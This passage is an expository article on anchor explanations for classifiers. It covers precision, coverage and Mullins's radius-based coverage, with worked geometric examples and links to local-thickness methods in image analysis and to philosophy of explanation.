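# Coverage as a measure of how general a local explanation is, and the choice of the largest anchor

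## What is an anchor, and what does its coverage tell a reader?

In machine learning, an anchor is a short rule that explains a single prediction of a classifier. It consists of a few conditions that the input meets, and the classifier gives the same label to all, or nearly all, other inputs that meet them. An anchor's coverage is how widely the rule applies, which most researchers measure as the share of all inputs that meet its conditions. When several anchors explain the same prediction, the usual advice is to choose the one with the largest coverage.

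A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Suppose a lender's classifier looks at only two features, age and income, and returns "approve" or "refuse". Applicants are between 20 and 70 years old and earn between nothing and $100,000 a year. The feature space is the set of all possible inputs. Here it is a rectangle with age along one side and income along the other, and each applicant is a point in it. The classifier approves everyone aged 30 or over who earns at least $40,000 and everyone under 30 who earns at least $60,000, and refuses the rest. The approved points form a large rectangle with a notch in one corner. This shape is the label region for "approve", and the rest of the feature space is the label region for "refuse". *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier* (Mullins, 2019) defines a classifier as a division of the feature space into such regions,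 one for each label.

Nobody can draw the label regions of a classifier with hundreds of features, so researchers often settle for a local explanation, which accounts for the label of one input and not the whole space. But people want to apply what they learn to other inputs. An applicant who hears that her income got her the loan will draw conclusions about her brother's application too, and a local explanation may not support those conclusions.

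### How far does "not" reach?

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses movie reviews to illustrate the difficulty. The researchers trained a neural network to label sentences as positive or negative, and explained its predictions with LIME, their earlier method. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the classifier's behaviour around one input and lists the features with their weights. The network labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, and a reader of the LIME explanation could easily conclude that "not" makes a review more positive. That is true in this sentence but not in one with "not good", and the list of weights doesn't show where the first explanation stops holding.

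The anchor for the first sentence is the pair of words "not" and "bad", and for the second it is "not" and "good". The reader can expect the corresponding label when both words in a pair are present, but the explanation does not apply if either is missing. A survey of explanation methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), treats local linear models and local rules as the two ends of one design space and reports that Anchors remains a common baseline for comparison.

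The limits of the "not bad" rule are a little less clear than the example suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on sentences they generated from the original by replacing the other words with similar ones of the same part of speech, which keeps the length fixed. At least 95% of such sentences are classified as positive. That guarantee doesn't apply to a long, furious review that happens to contain "not bad", because this method wouldn't generate one.

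### From readers to rules

The same three researchers had set out the idea two years earlier in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a paper for a NIPS workshop on interpretable machine learning. They started by asking whether people can accurately predict what a model will do, and they judged an explanation by three properties. Coverage was how often people think they can predict the model. Precision was how often they are right when they think so. Effort was the work of understanding the explanation or applying it to a new case.

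In this version, coverage and precision are facts about people. By 2018 Ribeiro and colleagues had also defined both as properties of the rule itself, which a computer can estimate without human users. This is reasonable if readers can tell when a rule applies to a new input, as they mostly can with if-then rules, because then the cases they feel able to predict are roughly the cases the rule covers. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) makes the same point formally, noting that an anchor applies to an input if the input lies inside the anchor's region. The two definitions can still give different values, which is partly why the 2018 paper includes a small study with human users.

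### Precision and coverage, defined

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for the input to explain and $A$ for a rule, with $A(z)=1$ when an input $z$ meets all the conditions in $A$. The last ingredient is a distribution $D$ over inputs, which fixes how likely each kind of input is. Then

$$\text{precision}(A) = P_{z \sim D}\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid A(z) = 1\big), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P_{z \sim D}\big(A(z) = 1\big).$$

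Precision is the share of inputs inside the rule's region that get the same label as $x$. Coverage is the probability that a random input falls inside that region. It may be called probability coverage to distinguish it from other measures of size. Mullins, for instance, uses round regions and defines coverage as the radius, a geometric measure that doesn't depend on a probability distribution.

A rule is an anchor for $x$ if $x$ meets it and its precision reaches some threshold $\tau$, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. With $\tau = 1$, the anchor is a strictly sufficient condition for the label, but it usually isn't a necessary one. "Aged 30 or over and earning at least $40,000" suffices for the loan, yet a 25-year-old earning $65,000 also gets one. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an anchor with precision 1 perfect.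 They also explain that conditions such as "age at least 30" define a box in the feature space, which may be unbounded in some directions.

An applicant is 45 and earns $70,000. If we assume for simplicity that applicants are spread evenly over the rectangle, we can calculate the figures for five rules she meets from areas alone.

| Rule | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | 1.00 | 0.56 |
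| Income at least $40,000 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Income at least $40,000, age at least 30 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Income at least $60,000 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Income $69,000 to $71,000, age 44 to 46 | 0.0008 | 1.00 |

The second rule falls short of full precision because it includes applicants under 30 who earn between $40,000 and $60,000, whom the classifier refuses. Adding a condition to exclude them fixes this but lowers coverage. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes this as a general pattern in which coverage falls and precision rises as a rule gains conditions. An added condition can never increase coverage, because it can't let more inputs in. Precision tends to rise but can fall. For example, adding "under 50", which is also true of this applicant, would have lowered precision from 0.93 to 0.89, because it removes only approved applicants.

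Ribeiro and colleagues trained a large set of decision trees to predict which loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. One of their anchors for "bad loan" has a single condition, a FICO score (an American credit rating) of 649 or less. Another anchor, for a loan in the middle range, has two conditions. It predicts "good loan" when the score is between 649 and 699 and the amount is between $5,400 and $10,000.

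Anyone with a table of records can estimate coverage and precision by counting. In *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026), coverage is the fraction of all records that meet a rule, and precision is the fraction of those records that have the predicted class. Obregon counts the true classes in the data, whereas an anchor's precision counts the classifier's own labels, but the arithmetic is the same. Precision is called rule accuracy in earlier work on rule learning and confidence in association rule mining.

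### Why precision is not enough

Three of the five rules in the table have perfect precision, so we can't use precision to choose among them. We can always get a rule with perfect precision by repeating every feature of the input, as in "aged 45 and earning exactly $70,000". Anyone who meets this rule gets the applicant's label, because the classifier receives the same input for both people. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this rule as a valid anchor but add that it is "of little use".

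Telling the applicant that the classifier approves a 45-year-old on $70,000 is of little use, because she already knew that prediction and was asking for an explanation of it. Günther and colleagues generalize this point. A person who has seen one prediction can already rule out every classifier that would have labelled that input differently, so a useful explanation should rule out more. An explanation that merely restates the prediction is perfectly faithful to the classifier but rules out no further classifiers.

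When features vary continuously, a single point has probability zero. The precision of an anchor that covers only that point is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined. But this hardly removes the problem, because the last rule in the table is almost as narrow and has a precision of 1. By the standard of Günther and colleagues, this rule counts as informative, since random applicants sometimes fall in the box and a reader then knows their label. That standard is low, because the box holds only 8 applicants in 10,000 and a reader learns nothing from the rule about anyone else.

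Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, complain that many methods with a logical guarantee of correctness produce explanations this narrow, with rules of the form "feature equals value" that few inputs meet. In their medical example, an analysis that holds for patients who are 180 cm tall and 56 years old is less informative than one that holds for patients 175 to 185 cm tall and 50 to 60 years old. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar case in census data, where their model predicted with a probability of only 0.57 that a man earned more than $50,000 a year. Almost any change to his record flipped the prediction. His anchor needs nine conditions, including his country, race, marital status and occupation, and it gives little insight into the model except that he is close to the boundary between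 two labels.

Narrow rules have a statistical weakness as well, at least where the analyst estimates precision from existing records. If only five records meet a rule and all five belong to one class, the count gives a precision of 1.0, and Obregon points out that a search through many candidate rules will tend to favour just such lucky ones. (The original Anchors method can generate fresh inputs inside the rule's region and query the model about them, which eases this particular worry.)

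The whole label region is as uninformative an explanation as a very small region. In the loan example, it has precision 1 and coverage 0.56, which is higher coverage than any perfect rule in the table has. But it only tells an applicant that "the classifier approved you because you are among the people it approves". Mullins therefore does not accept every sufficient condition as an anchor. The region must also have a simple definition, so that its points have something in common besides the label. This requirement has to come before choosing the largest region, because otherwise the choice would be the whole label region.

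### The rule of the largest anchor

With simplicity and precision secured, coverage decides. Ribeiro and colleagues state the choice as an optimisation problem,

$$\max_{A}\ \text{coverage}(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{precision}(A) \ge \tau,$$

with the proviso that the constraint need only hold with high probability, since they estimate precision from samples. In plain words: among sufficiently precise anchors, take the one with the largest coverage. The rule has lasted. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) describes the method in these terms, while noting that the standard software for text looks for the shortest anchor as a cheaper stand-in, and Yu and colleagues define the output of Anchors in the same way in a paper for a 2026 conference.

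The choice of anchor depends on the precision threshold. Of the five rules in the table, "income at least $40,000, age at least 30" is selected at a threshold of 0.95. At 0.90, the selected rule is "income at least $40,000", which is shorter and covers more people but would mislead a 25-year-old earning $50,000. *ReasonX* (2026) reports the same trade-off in an experiment with 100 test inputs, where a stricter precision requirement made the rules from Anchors less general.

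Readers can use an anchor's coverage to see how much of the population the explanation applies to. Seldon's *Anchors*, the manual for a widely available implementation, gives a typical example in which the model predicts an income of at most $50,000 for someone who has never married and is recorded as a child in the household, with precision 1.00 and coverage 0.13. These two facts are therefore enough to determine the prediction for about one person in eight. Coverage is often much lower, though it varies. On three datasets, Ribeiro and colleagues found average coverage ranging from 1.1% of test inputs, for a neural network that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested, to 28.6%, for a simple model of loans.

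High coverage also needs careful interpretation. An anchor with no conditions has coverage 1, and it passes the precision test whenever the classifier gives nearly everyone the same label. Seldon warns that this can happen with very unbalanced data. If the lender approved 97% of applicants, the largest anchor for any approval would be the empty one. It would show that the lender approves almost everyone, but it wouldn't tell an applicant what counted in her favour.

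Ribeiro and colleagues justify the preference for coverage only briefly, saying that a larger anchor describes the model's behaviour on more of the input space. Mullins (2023), in *The Shape of Explanations*, writes more cautiously that users will usually prefer greater coverage, though some may care more about having fewer features in the rule. A larger anchor describes more of the model's behaviour by definition, but it takes a separate argument to show that it also better explains the one prediction somebody asked about.

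## How is coverage at a point defined by the largest ball that fits?

The advice to choose the largest anchor can be followed only if a largest one exists. We can check this most easily with radius coverage, the geometric measure that Mullins proposed in 2019, because in simple cases we can calculate it exactly for every point.

### From a classifier to a number

Suppose each input is a list of $n$ numbers, and so a point in $n$-dimensional Euclidean space, $\mathbb{R}^n$. A classifier $P$ partitions this space into label regions that do not overlap and together cover it. Mullins allows the regions to leave out a refinement set, which contains points the analyst wants to ignore, typically those on the boundary between two labels. This set must be negligible, meaning that it has zero volume and is "meagre", a topological notion of thinness that lines and smooth curves in the plane satisfy.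 Classifiers in actual use have an empty refinement set, and Mullins calls them ordinary. Removing a negligible set of points from the label regions turns an ordinary classifier into a refined one.

The framework treats every feature as a continuous number. A yes-or-no feature becomes 0 or 1, even though the values in between have no meaning. Mullins admits that this isn't fully general but points out that many popular models do the same.

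Write $P(x)$ for the label region that contains the input $x$, and $B(c,r)$ for the open ball with centre $c$ and radius $r$, which consists of all points whose distance from $c$ is less than $r$. In the plane this is a disc without its rim. An anchor for $x$ is an open ball that contains $x$ and lies entirely inside the label region of $x$:

$$x \in B(c,r) \subset P(x).$$

All points in such a ball get the same label, so this definition has no precision threshold like the 95% used by Ribeiro and colleagues. The coverage of the anchor is $r$.

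A point with one anchor has infinitely many, because any small enough ball around $x$ inside the first anchor is an anchor too. Mullins takes the one with the greatest coverage as the best explanation, and defines the classifier's coverage at $x$ as

$$C_P(x) = \sup\{\, r : x \in B(c,r) \subset P(x) \text{ for some centre } c \,\}.$$

The supremum of a set of numbers, written sup, is the smallest number that no member of the set exceeds. The set need not contain it. For example, the supremum of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on is 1. If $x$ has no anchor, Mullins sets the coverage at $x$ to zero. The coverage is infinite if the radii of the anchors of $x$ have no upper bound.

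### Why a ball counts as simple

An anchor must have a simple definition, or the whole label region would qualify. Balls are simple in an everyday sense, since $n+1$ numbers (the centre and the radius) describe one completely. Mullins calls them "definably simple" because they are the building blocks of open sets, which form the lowest level of the Borel hierarchy. A set is open if each of its points has a ball around it that stays inside the set, and every open set is a union of countably many balls. The hierarchy ranks sets by how many rounds of unions, intersections and complements it takes to construct them from open sets, and Mullins gives open sets a rank of 1.

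Having rank 1 does not make an explanation simple. A label region with ten thousand corners also has rank 1 once we remove its boundary, but it would not be a simple explanation. The argument for balls therefore has to rest on their being building blocks, but open rectangles are building blocks too, since every open set is a union of countably many of them.

In 2023 Mullins accepted this and stated as a design principle that explanations in continuous feature spaces can take "nearly any desired shape". Any ball around $x$ contains a smaller rectangle around $x$, and any rectangle around $x$ contains a smaller ball, so the choice between them never affects whether a point has an anchor. It can affect how large the anchors get, which is what the 2019 definition is about.

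### The ball need not have $x$ at its centre

The definition lets $x$ lie anywhere in the ball, even right next to the rim. This separates coverage from a more familiar quantity, the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. Researchers on robustness, who study whether small changes to an input flip its label, write this distance as

$$r_f(x) = \inf\{\, \|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \,\}.$$

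Here $\delta$ is a change to the input, $\|\delta\|$ is its length, and inf, the infimum, is the largest number that no member of the set falls below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, calls $r_f(x)$ the local robust radius. It equals the radius of the largest open ball centred at $x$ on which the label stays the same.

*Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (Zheng, 2025) gives an example with a single feature between 0 and 1. The classifier assigns label 1 to inputs from 0.2 to 0.8 and label 2 to the rest. The robustness radius is 0.3 at the input 0.5 but only 0.05 at 0.25. The coverage is 0.3 at both inputs because both lie in the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, which is a one-dimensional ball of radius 0.3.

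The two quantities are closely related:

$$C_P(x) = \sup\{\, r_f(c) : \|x-c\| < r_f(c) \,\}.$$

Coverage at $x$ is the supremum of the radii of the single-label balls, centered at any point $c$, that reach $x$. If $x$ is not on the boundary, it is one of these centers, so coverage is at least the robustness radius and can be far larger.

The robustness radius and coverage suit different questions. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the robustness radius to detect mistakes, on the idea that a classifier deserves less trust near its boundary. For one image classifier, the median radius was 0.00089 for correctly classified images and 0.00017 for misclassified ones. Coverage might not separate the two groups, because a point close to the boundary can still belong to a large ball on its own side. Coverage is better suited to asking how far an explanation extends, since the explanation need not extend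 equally in all directions.

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) starts from an existing explanation of one example, such as a list of feature weights, and looks for the largest cube centred on that example in which the explanation stays accurate enough. If the explanation fails just to the left of the example but holds for a long way to the right, the cube will be small.

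### A strip, where many anchors tie

Suppose a label region is the vertical strip of points $(x_1, x_2)$ with $-1 < x_1 < 1$. A disc with centre $(c_1, c_2)$ and radius $r$ fits inside if $|c_1| + r \le 1$, so the largest discs that fit have radius 1 and are centred on the midline, where $c_1 = 0$. Every point of the strip lies in such a disc, so every point has coverage 1. The point (0.99, 0), only 0.01 from the boundary, has the same coverage as a point on the midline.

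Infinitely many anchors have the supremum as their radius here. For the point (0, 0), any disc of radius 1 centred at $(0, t)$ works if $t$ is between -1 and 1. For (0.99, 0), $t$ must be between about -0.14 and 0.14, which still leaves infinitely many discs. Discs for the same point can give quite different explanations. For (0, 0), the disc centred at (0, 0.9) covers heights from -0.1 to 1.9, while the one centred at (0, -0.9) covers heights from -1.9 to 0.1. Coverage gives no reason to prefer either. We could break the tie by choosing the disc whose centre is closest to $x$, but Mullins doesn't include a tie-breaking rule.

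Membership of the strip depends only on $x_1$, so the natural explanation is "$x_1$ is between -1 and 1", with no condition on $x_2$. A disc can't express this because it limits $x_2$ as tightly as $x_1$. Its radius depends on the region's narrowest dimension, however long the others are.

### A quarter-plane, where the largest anchor is missing

Now let the label region be the open quarter-plane of points with both coordinates greater than zero. A disc fits inside if neither coordinate of its centre is less than its radius. We want the largest disc that still reaches a given point $(a, b)$. A large disc reaches furthest towards the corner if its centre is at $(r, r)$, where it touches both edges. That disc contains $(a, b)$ when

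$$(a-r)^2 + (b-r)^2 < r^2,$$

which rearranges to

$$r^2 - 2(a+b)r + a^2 + b^2 < 0.$$

The solutions are all the radii strictly between $a+b-\sqrt{2ab}$ and $a+b+\sqrt{2ab}$. The coverage at $(a, b)$ is the upper limit,

$$C_P(a,b) = a + b + \sqrt{2ab}.$$

At (1, 1) this is $2+\sqrt{2}$, or about 3.41. A disc of radius 3.4 centred at (3.4, 3.4) is an anchor for (1, 1), since its centre is about 3.394 away from that point. If the radius is exactly $2+\sqrt{2}$, the point lies on the rim, which an open disc doesn't include. So no anchor for (1, 1) has coverage equal to the classifier's coverage there, and for any anchor we pick, there is a slightly larger one.

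An anchor is maximal if we can't enlarge it without including a point with another label, and maximum if no other anchor for the same input has greater coverage. Every disc that touches both edges of the quarter-plane is maximal, because any larger disc containing it would cross an edge. The point (1, 1) has infinitely many of these maximal anchors, with radii between about 0.59 and 3.41, but no maximum anchor. An algorithm that grows a ball until it can't be enlarged further could stop at any of them.

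The formula also shows how little the distance to the boundary reveals about coverage.

| Point | Distance to boundary | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3.41 |
| (0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| (1, 0.01) | 0.01 | 1.15 |
| (100, 0.01) | 0.01 | 101.42 |

The last three points are equally close to the boundary, but their coverage varies by a factor of about 3,000. Near the corner, two edges limit the size of the disc. Far along one edge, the boundary near the disc is almost a straight line, so a large disc can fit against it.

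### A half-plane, where anchors grow forever

If the boundary is a single straight line, coverage has no upper limit. For any point $(a, b)$ in the open half-plane $x_1 > 0$, the disc with centre $(r, b)$ and radius $r$ touches the boundary without crossing it, and contains $(a, b)$ whenever $r > a/2$. Since $r$ can be arbitrarily large, the coverage at $(a, b)$ is infinite, however close the point is to the line. There is no maximum anchor, or even a maximal one, because every disc in the half-plane fits inside a larger disc in the same half-plane.

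"The largest anchor" therefore describes a single ball only in favourable cases, such as when the label region is itself an open disc. In the quarter-plane, we could settle for an anchor whose radius is within a small tolerance of the supremum. This doesn't work in the half-plane, where the supremum is infinite and every anchor has a finite radius. Real features, such as age, often have limits. If anchors have to stay inside a bounded feature space, coverage is always finite, although there can still be ties or no largest anchor.

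### Points with no anchor

In the loan example, an applicant who is 45 and earns exactly $40,000 has no ball-shaped anchor, because any open disc that contains her also contains people of about her age who earn slightly less, whom the lender refuses. Her coverage is zero, even though the rule "income at least $40,000, age at least 30" includes her and has perfect precision. The rule can include her because "at least" includes incomes of exactly $40,000, whereas an open ball excludes its edge.

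This problem arises for ordinary classifiers whenever a label region includes part of its boundary. The refinement set was meant for such cases, since it lets us remove the boundary and measure coverage at the remaining points.

Mullins also gives an example in which no point has an anchor. A classifier with one feature assigns one label to the rational numbers, which are fractions of whole numbers, and another to the irrational numbers, such as $\sqrt{2}$. Every interval contains both kinds of number, so every point has coverage zero. Nobody would deploy this classifier, but it shows that the definition doesn't guarantee an anchor. It also shows that rare exceptions can reduce radius coverage to zero without lowering probability coverage. If inputs come from a continuous distribution, a random input is irrational with probability 1, so a rule with no conditions has precision 1 and coverage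 1 for any irrational input.

The same trick works on any classifier. If the analyst moves all the points with rational coordinates into the refinement set, which is allowed because they are negligible, every ball contains a removed point. The coverage of a linear classifier then drops from infinite almost everywhere to zero everywhere, although the change affects a random input with probability zero. Refinement is useful for removing a boundary, but the analyst has to choose sensibly which points to remove.

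In the later framework, Mullins shows that a classifier has anchors at all but a negligible set of points exactly when each label region consists of an open set plus a negligible remainder. If nearly every point of a region has an anchor, the union of those anchors is the open set. Conversely, every point of an open set has a ball around it that lies inside the set. Mullins also shows that a majority vote among classifiers with this property has the property too, and conjectures that all classifiers people deploy have it. But an anchor can be arbitrarily small, so this property is much weaker than having large coverage.

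### Which classifier has infinite coverage everywhere?

Mullins compares whole classifiers by the infimum and supremum of their coverage over all points of the feature space. A classifier has "zero pointwise coverage" if the supremum is zero, meaning that no point has an anchor. It has "infinite pointwise coverage" if the infimum is infinite, meaning that every point has anchors of unlimited size.

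The main theorem is that a classifier with at least two labels has infinite pointwise coverage if and only if it is a linear classifier with its boundary removed. A linear classifier with two labels compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Its boundary is a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and each label's region is the half-space on one side. The argument for the half-plane works in any number of dimensions, so it already proves that linear classifiers with their boundary removed have infinite pointwise coverage.

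The other direction depends on the fact that if balls of unbounded size all contain the same point $x$, together they fill at least a half-space with $x$ on its edge. Intuitively, the surface of a very large ball looks flat from close by, as the Earth's does.

To see why it's true, put $x$ at the origin and let the balls have centres $q_1, q_2, \dots$ and ever larger radii. If the centres stay within a bounded distance of $x$, the balls swallow the whole space. Otherwise the centres recede. Seen from $x$, each centre lies in some direction, and infinitely many directions must crowd around at least one limiting direction, so we can keep just the balls whose centres approach it. Let $p$ be any point whose direction makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the limiting one. Since $x$ is in the ball around $q_n$, the point $p$ is in it too if it is closer to $q_n$ than $x$ is. By the law of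 cosines, this happens when

$$\|p\| < 2\,\|q_n\|\cos\theta_n,$$

where $\theta_n$ is the angle between the directions of $p$ and $q_n$. The left side is fixed and the right side grows without limit as the centres recede, so some ball eventually contains $p$. The same goes for every other point on that side of $x$.

Suppose a classifier has infinite coverage everywhere. Each of its label regions then contains a half-space. Half-spaces with different labels cannot overlap, so they must have parallel edges and face away from each other. A third label would need a third half-space, which would overlap at least one of the first two, so there are exactly two labels.

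We still need to show that each region is a half-space. From any point $w$ in one region, we can step slightly towards the other region without leaving an anchor for $w$. The half-space that belongs to the new point contains $w$. The region is therefore a union of parallel half-spaces that face the same way, which is also a half-space. Any gap between the two regions would belong to the refinement set, which contains no ball, so the gap can only be a single hyperplane.

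Finding an input 0.01 away from $x$ with a different label proves that the robustness radius is at most 0.01, but it gives no upper bound on coverage, because a huge ball may still fit on the other side of $x$. In the plane, proving that the coverage at $x$ is finite takes at least three differently labelled inputs that form a triangle with $x$ strictly inside, because any half-plane with $x$ on its edge then contains at least one of them.

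Geometers have studied the infimum of coverage over a single label region in terms of $r$-convexity. Cotsakis (2022), in *Computable bounds for the reach and r-convexity of subsets of Rd*, explains that a set is $r$-convex if its complement is a union of open balls of radius $r$. If every point of a label region has coverage greater than $r$, the region is a union of such balls, so its complement is $r$-convex. The infimum of coverage over the region is the supremum of the values of $r$ for which the complement is $r$-convex. As $r$ grows, $r$-convexity approaches ordinary convexity, which uses half-spaces instead of balls. This gives another way to see the theorem, because only a flat boundary leaves both sides convex.

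A set can be $r$-convex for every $r$ without being convex. Cotsakis notes that this is true of any non-convex closed set lying within a hyperplane, such as two separate points in the plane. If we move those two points to the refinement set and give everything else one label, every remaining point has infinite coverage, including those directly between the two points, because a very large disc can extend slightly through the gap. This is why the theorem needs at least two labels.

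### How far the theorem depends on round balls

In *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier*, Mullins uses the theorem to answer which classifier is most explainable. The result holds for any weights and any number of features, so a linear classifier with 500 features is as explainable by this measure as one with two. The result also depends on the shape of the anchors.

Suppose we use squares with sides parallel to the axes, and measure coverage as half the side. (The three works on centred regions mentioned above all use distances whose "balls" are squares or cubes.) In the open quarter-plane, a square with one corner at the origin contains $(1, 1)$ if its side is longer than 1, and the side can be arbitrarily long. Once we remove the boundary, every point outside the quarter-plane lies in the half-plane $x_1 < 0$ or the half-plane $x_2 < 0$, which contains squares of any size around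 it. With square anchors, a classifier that separates a quarter-plane from the rest therefore has infinite coverage everywhere, so the linear classifier is no longer the only one that does. The quarter-plane classifier is a small decision tree that checks whether $x_1 > 0$ and then whether $x_2 > 0$, so it is not surprising that rectangular anchors suit it.

### What the infimum and supremum leave out

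With round balls, coverage for the same quarter-plane classifier has infimum 0 and supremum infinity, which is the least informative summary possible. The infimum is 0 because coverage inside the quarter-plane is $a+b+\sqrt{2ab}$, which shrinks towards zero near the corner. The supremum is infinity because every point outside the quarter-plane has infinite coverage.

Another classifier gives one label to the right half of the plane and divides the left half into a fine checkerboard of two other labels. Its coverage also has infimum 0, because of the corners of the squares, and supremum infinity, because of the right half. The quarter-plane classifier has the same infimum and supremum, although most people would find it much easier to explain. An ordinary linear classifier also has these values before we remove its boundary, since its boundary points have coverage zero.

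A single convex corner in a label region brings the infimum down to zero. The infimum is more informative for regions without corners. Suppose one label region is a disc of radius 5 and the other is everything outside it. With the boundary removed, every point in the disc has coverage 5 and every point outside has infinite coverage. The infimum is 5, which measures how sharply the boundary curves, and the supremum is still infinity.

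### Local thickness in image analysis

Bone researchers used the same construction more than twenty years before Mullins. Spongy bone is a mesh of small plates and rods, and doctors want to know how thick they are, for instance when studying osteoporosis. Earlier methods estimated thickness indirectly by assuming a particular structure, such as flat plates. In *A new method for the model‐independent assessment of thickness in three‐dimensional images*, Hildebrand and Rüegsegger (1997) pointed out that these estimates can be badly biased when real bone doesn't fit the assumption, and developed a measure that works for any shape.

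Dahl and Dahl (2023), in *Fast Local Thickness*, define it as follows. For an object $A$ and a point $x$ in it, the local thickness is the radius of the largest ball that fits within the object and contains the point:

$$t(x) = \max\{\, r : x \in S(c,r) \subseteq A \,\}.$$

This becomes coverage at a point if we replace the object with a label region. The remaining differences are small. $S(c,r)$ is a closed ball, which includes its surface, and a scanned object is bounded and can include its own surface. A largest ball therefore exists, and the formula can use a maximum instead of a supremum. Some software, such as the *Fast thickmap ImageJ/Fiji plugin*, reports the diameter, so we have to halve the result. Mullins cites none of this work and arrived at the definition from the anchors of Ribeiro and colleagues.

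Image analysts also had to choose between centred and off-centre balls. Coeurjolly (2012), in *Fast and Accurate Approximation of Digital Shape Thickness Distribution in Arbitrary Dimension*, argues for off-centre balls using a disc of radius $r$. If thickness at a point means distance to the edge, the average thickness of the disc is $r/3$, which doesn't match the intuitive idea of its thickness. If it means the radius of the largest ball that contains the point and fits inside the disc, the thickness is $r$ at every point.

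The computation starts from a digital image in which each pixel, or each voxel in three dimensions, is either inside or outside the object. The program first finds the distance from every inside voxel to the nearest outside one, which gives the radius of the largest ball centred there. It then draws all these balls and assigns to each voxel the radius of the largest ball that covers it. Most of the balls lie inside bigger ones, and Coeurjolly shows that it is enough to draw the maximal balls, which don't. Their centres form the medial axis, a kind of skeleton of the shape.

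The conventional algorithm is slow at drawing large balls in a large volume because its work grows with the seventh power of the number of voxels along one side. Dahl and Dahl calculate that if it takes one second for a volume with 512 voxels a side, it would take 24 days for a volume with 4,096. Their faster method expands all the balls together, one voxel at a time, which reduces the growth to the fourth power. On a two-dimensional image with 512 pixels a side, the faster method took 0.14 seconds, with an average error of about 0.15 pixels, while the conventional algorithm took 186 seconds.

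This literature also has a better summary than Mullins's infimum and supremum. Coeurjolly computes the whole distribution of thickness, which is the share of points with thickness at most $t$ for each $t$, and from it the mean and the spread. For classifiers over a bounded feature space, this distribution would easily distinguish the quarter-plane from the checkerboard, because points with tiny coverage would occupy only a small area near one corner for the quarter-plane but half the space for the checkerboard.

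We could compute the coverage map of the lender's classifier this way by computing its label at each point on a grid of ages and incomes. We would first have to decide how many dollars of income count as one year of age, since a disc is otherwise undefined, and the grid would miss any detail finer than its spacing. The method is impractical with many features, because a grid with ten features and 100 values for each has $10^{20}$ points.

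Yan and Weng note that nobody can compute even the centred radius exactly in reasonable time for a deep network. Researchers can often obtain a certificate instead, which *From Approximation to Emergence* describes as a proof that the robustness radius at some point is at least a given number. If a certificate guarantees one label within a distance $r$ of $c$, the open ball $B(c,r)$ is an anchor for every input inside it, so each of those inputs has coverage of at least $r$.

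## Why would a more general explanation be a stronger one?

Every perfect anchor for an applicant guarantees her label, so a larger one makes the prediction no more certain for her. If it still explains her result better, the reason must involve the other inputs it covers. Mullins gives a short argument for this in the 2019 paper. Philosophers of science have debated the same question for more than fifty years, mostly without reference to classifiers.

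### From the size of a ball to the strength of a reason

Mullins starts from the fact that coverage measures the size of a ball. Mullins must then infer that a bigger ball makes a more general explanation, because it applies to more of the feature space, and that a more general explanation gives a stronger reason for what the classifier did.

We can safely infer that a larger ball gives a more general explanation when it contains the smaller one, since it then covers every input the smaller one covers and others too. When neither ball contains the other, we have to compare their sizes as numbers, and the result depends on the units of the features and on whether we count possible inputs or likely ones.

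The second inference has less support. Mullins introduces it with "in turn, we may say" and follows it with an example. The same paper calls a model explainable when we can give a reason of "sufficient generality for the context of model usage", which is a weaker requirement. A doctor may need an explanation that holds for patients of roughly the same age, and any anchor that wide would be enough. Mullins gets from "general enough" to "as general as possible" by pointing out that all balls are equally simple, which leaves only size to choose by. That's a fair way to break a tie, but it doesn't show that size has anything to do with strength.

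### The overfitted tree

The example is a decision tree that is overfitted, so it has learned accidents of its training data. The tree has two labels, and each label's region consists of separate blocks with straight edges. Two points, $x$ and $y$, have the same label, and Mullins assumes that the tree is overfitted around $x$. The coverage at $x$ is visibly smaller than at $y$. Mullins concludes that coverage reflects the spurious learning and that the explanation for $x$ is much weaker.

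Suppose the lender's training data included one person earning $20,500 who repaid a loan, and the classifier now approves everyone who earns between $20,000 and $21,000, within a large region where it refuses everyone else. If $1,000 of income counts as one year of age and anchors must stay inside the feature space, a 45-year-old in the middle of this narrow band has a coverage of 0.5. The coverage is about 23.4 for a 45-year-old who earns $70,000, because a disc of that radius fits between the notch and the opposite corner of the rectangle.

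The first explanation, "The classifier approved you because you earn between $20,000 and $21,000", accurately describes what the classifier did, but it is a weak case for approving people in that range. "Reason" can mean why the classifier gave a label or a consideration in favour of giving it, and the narrow income range is a poor reason only in the second sense.

Small coverage may still be a useful warning, since accidents in the data often produce small regions. But Mullins doesn't claim a general link, and says that a classifier's explainability need not imply anything about whether it has learned correctly. A spurious pattern can fill half the feature space, and some correct patterns are narrow, such as the healthy range for potassium in the blood.

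The example also compares two inputs, but the advice to give the largest anchor concerns the choice between explanations for one input. All the anchors for the person in the sliver are narrow, so picking the largest doesn't help her much.

### Conditions that make no difference

A better argument for coverage starts from irrelevant conditions. In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) attacks the philosopher Carl Hempel's view that we explain an event by deriving it from true premises, including a general law, and so showing that it was to be expected. In one of Salmon's counterexamples, which he credits to Henry Kyburg, the explanation is that a sample of table salt dissolved because someone had cast a dissolving spell on it, and all salt under such a spell dissolves in water. In another, John Jones avoided pregnancy because he regularly took his wife's birth control pills, and every man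 who does so avoids pregnancy. In both cases the premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the spell and the pills are irrelevant, because salt dissolves in water without a spell and men don't get pregnant whether or not they take the pills.

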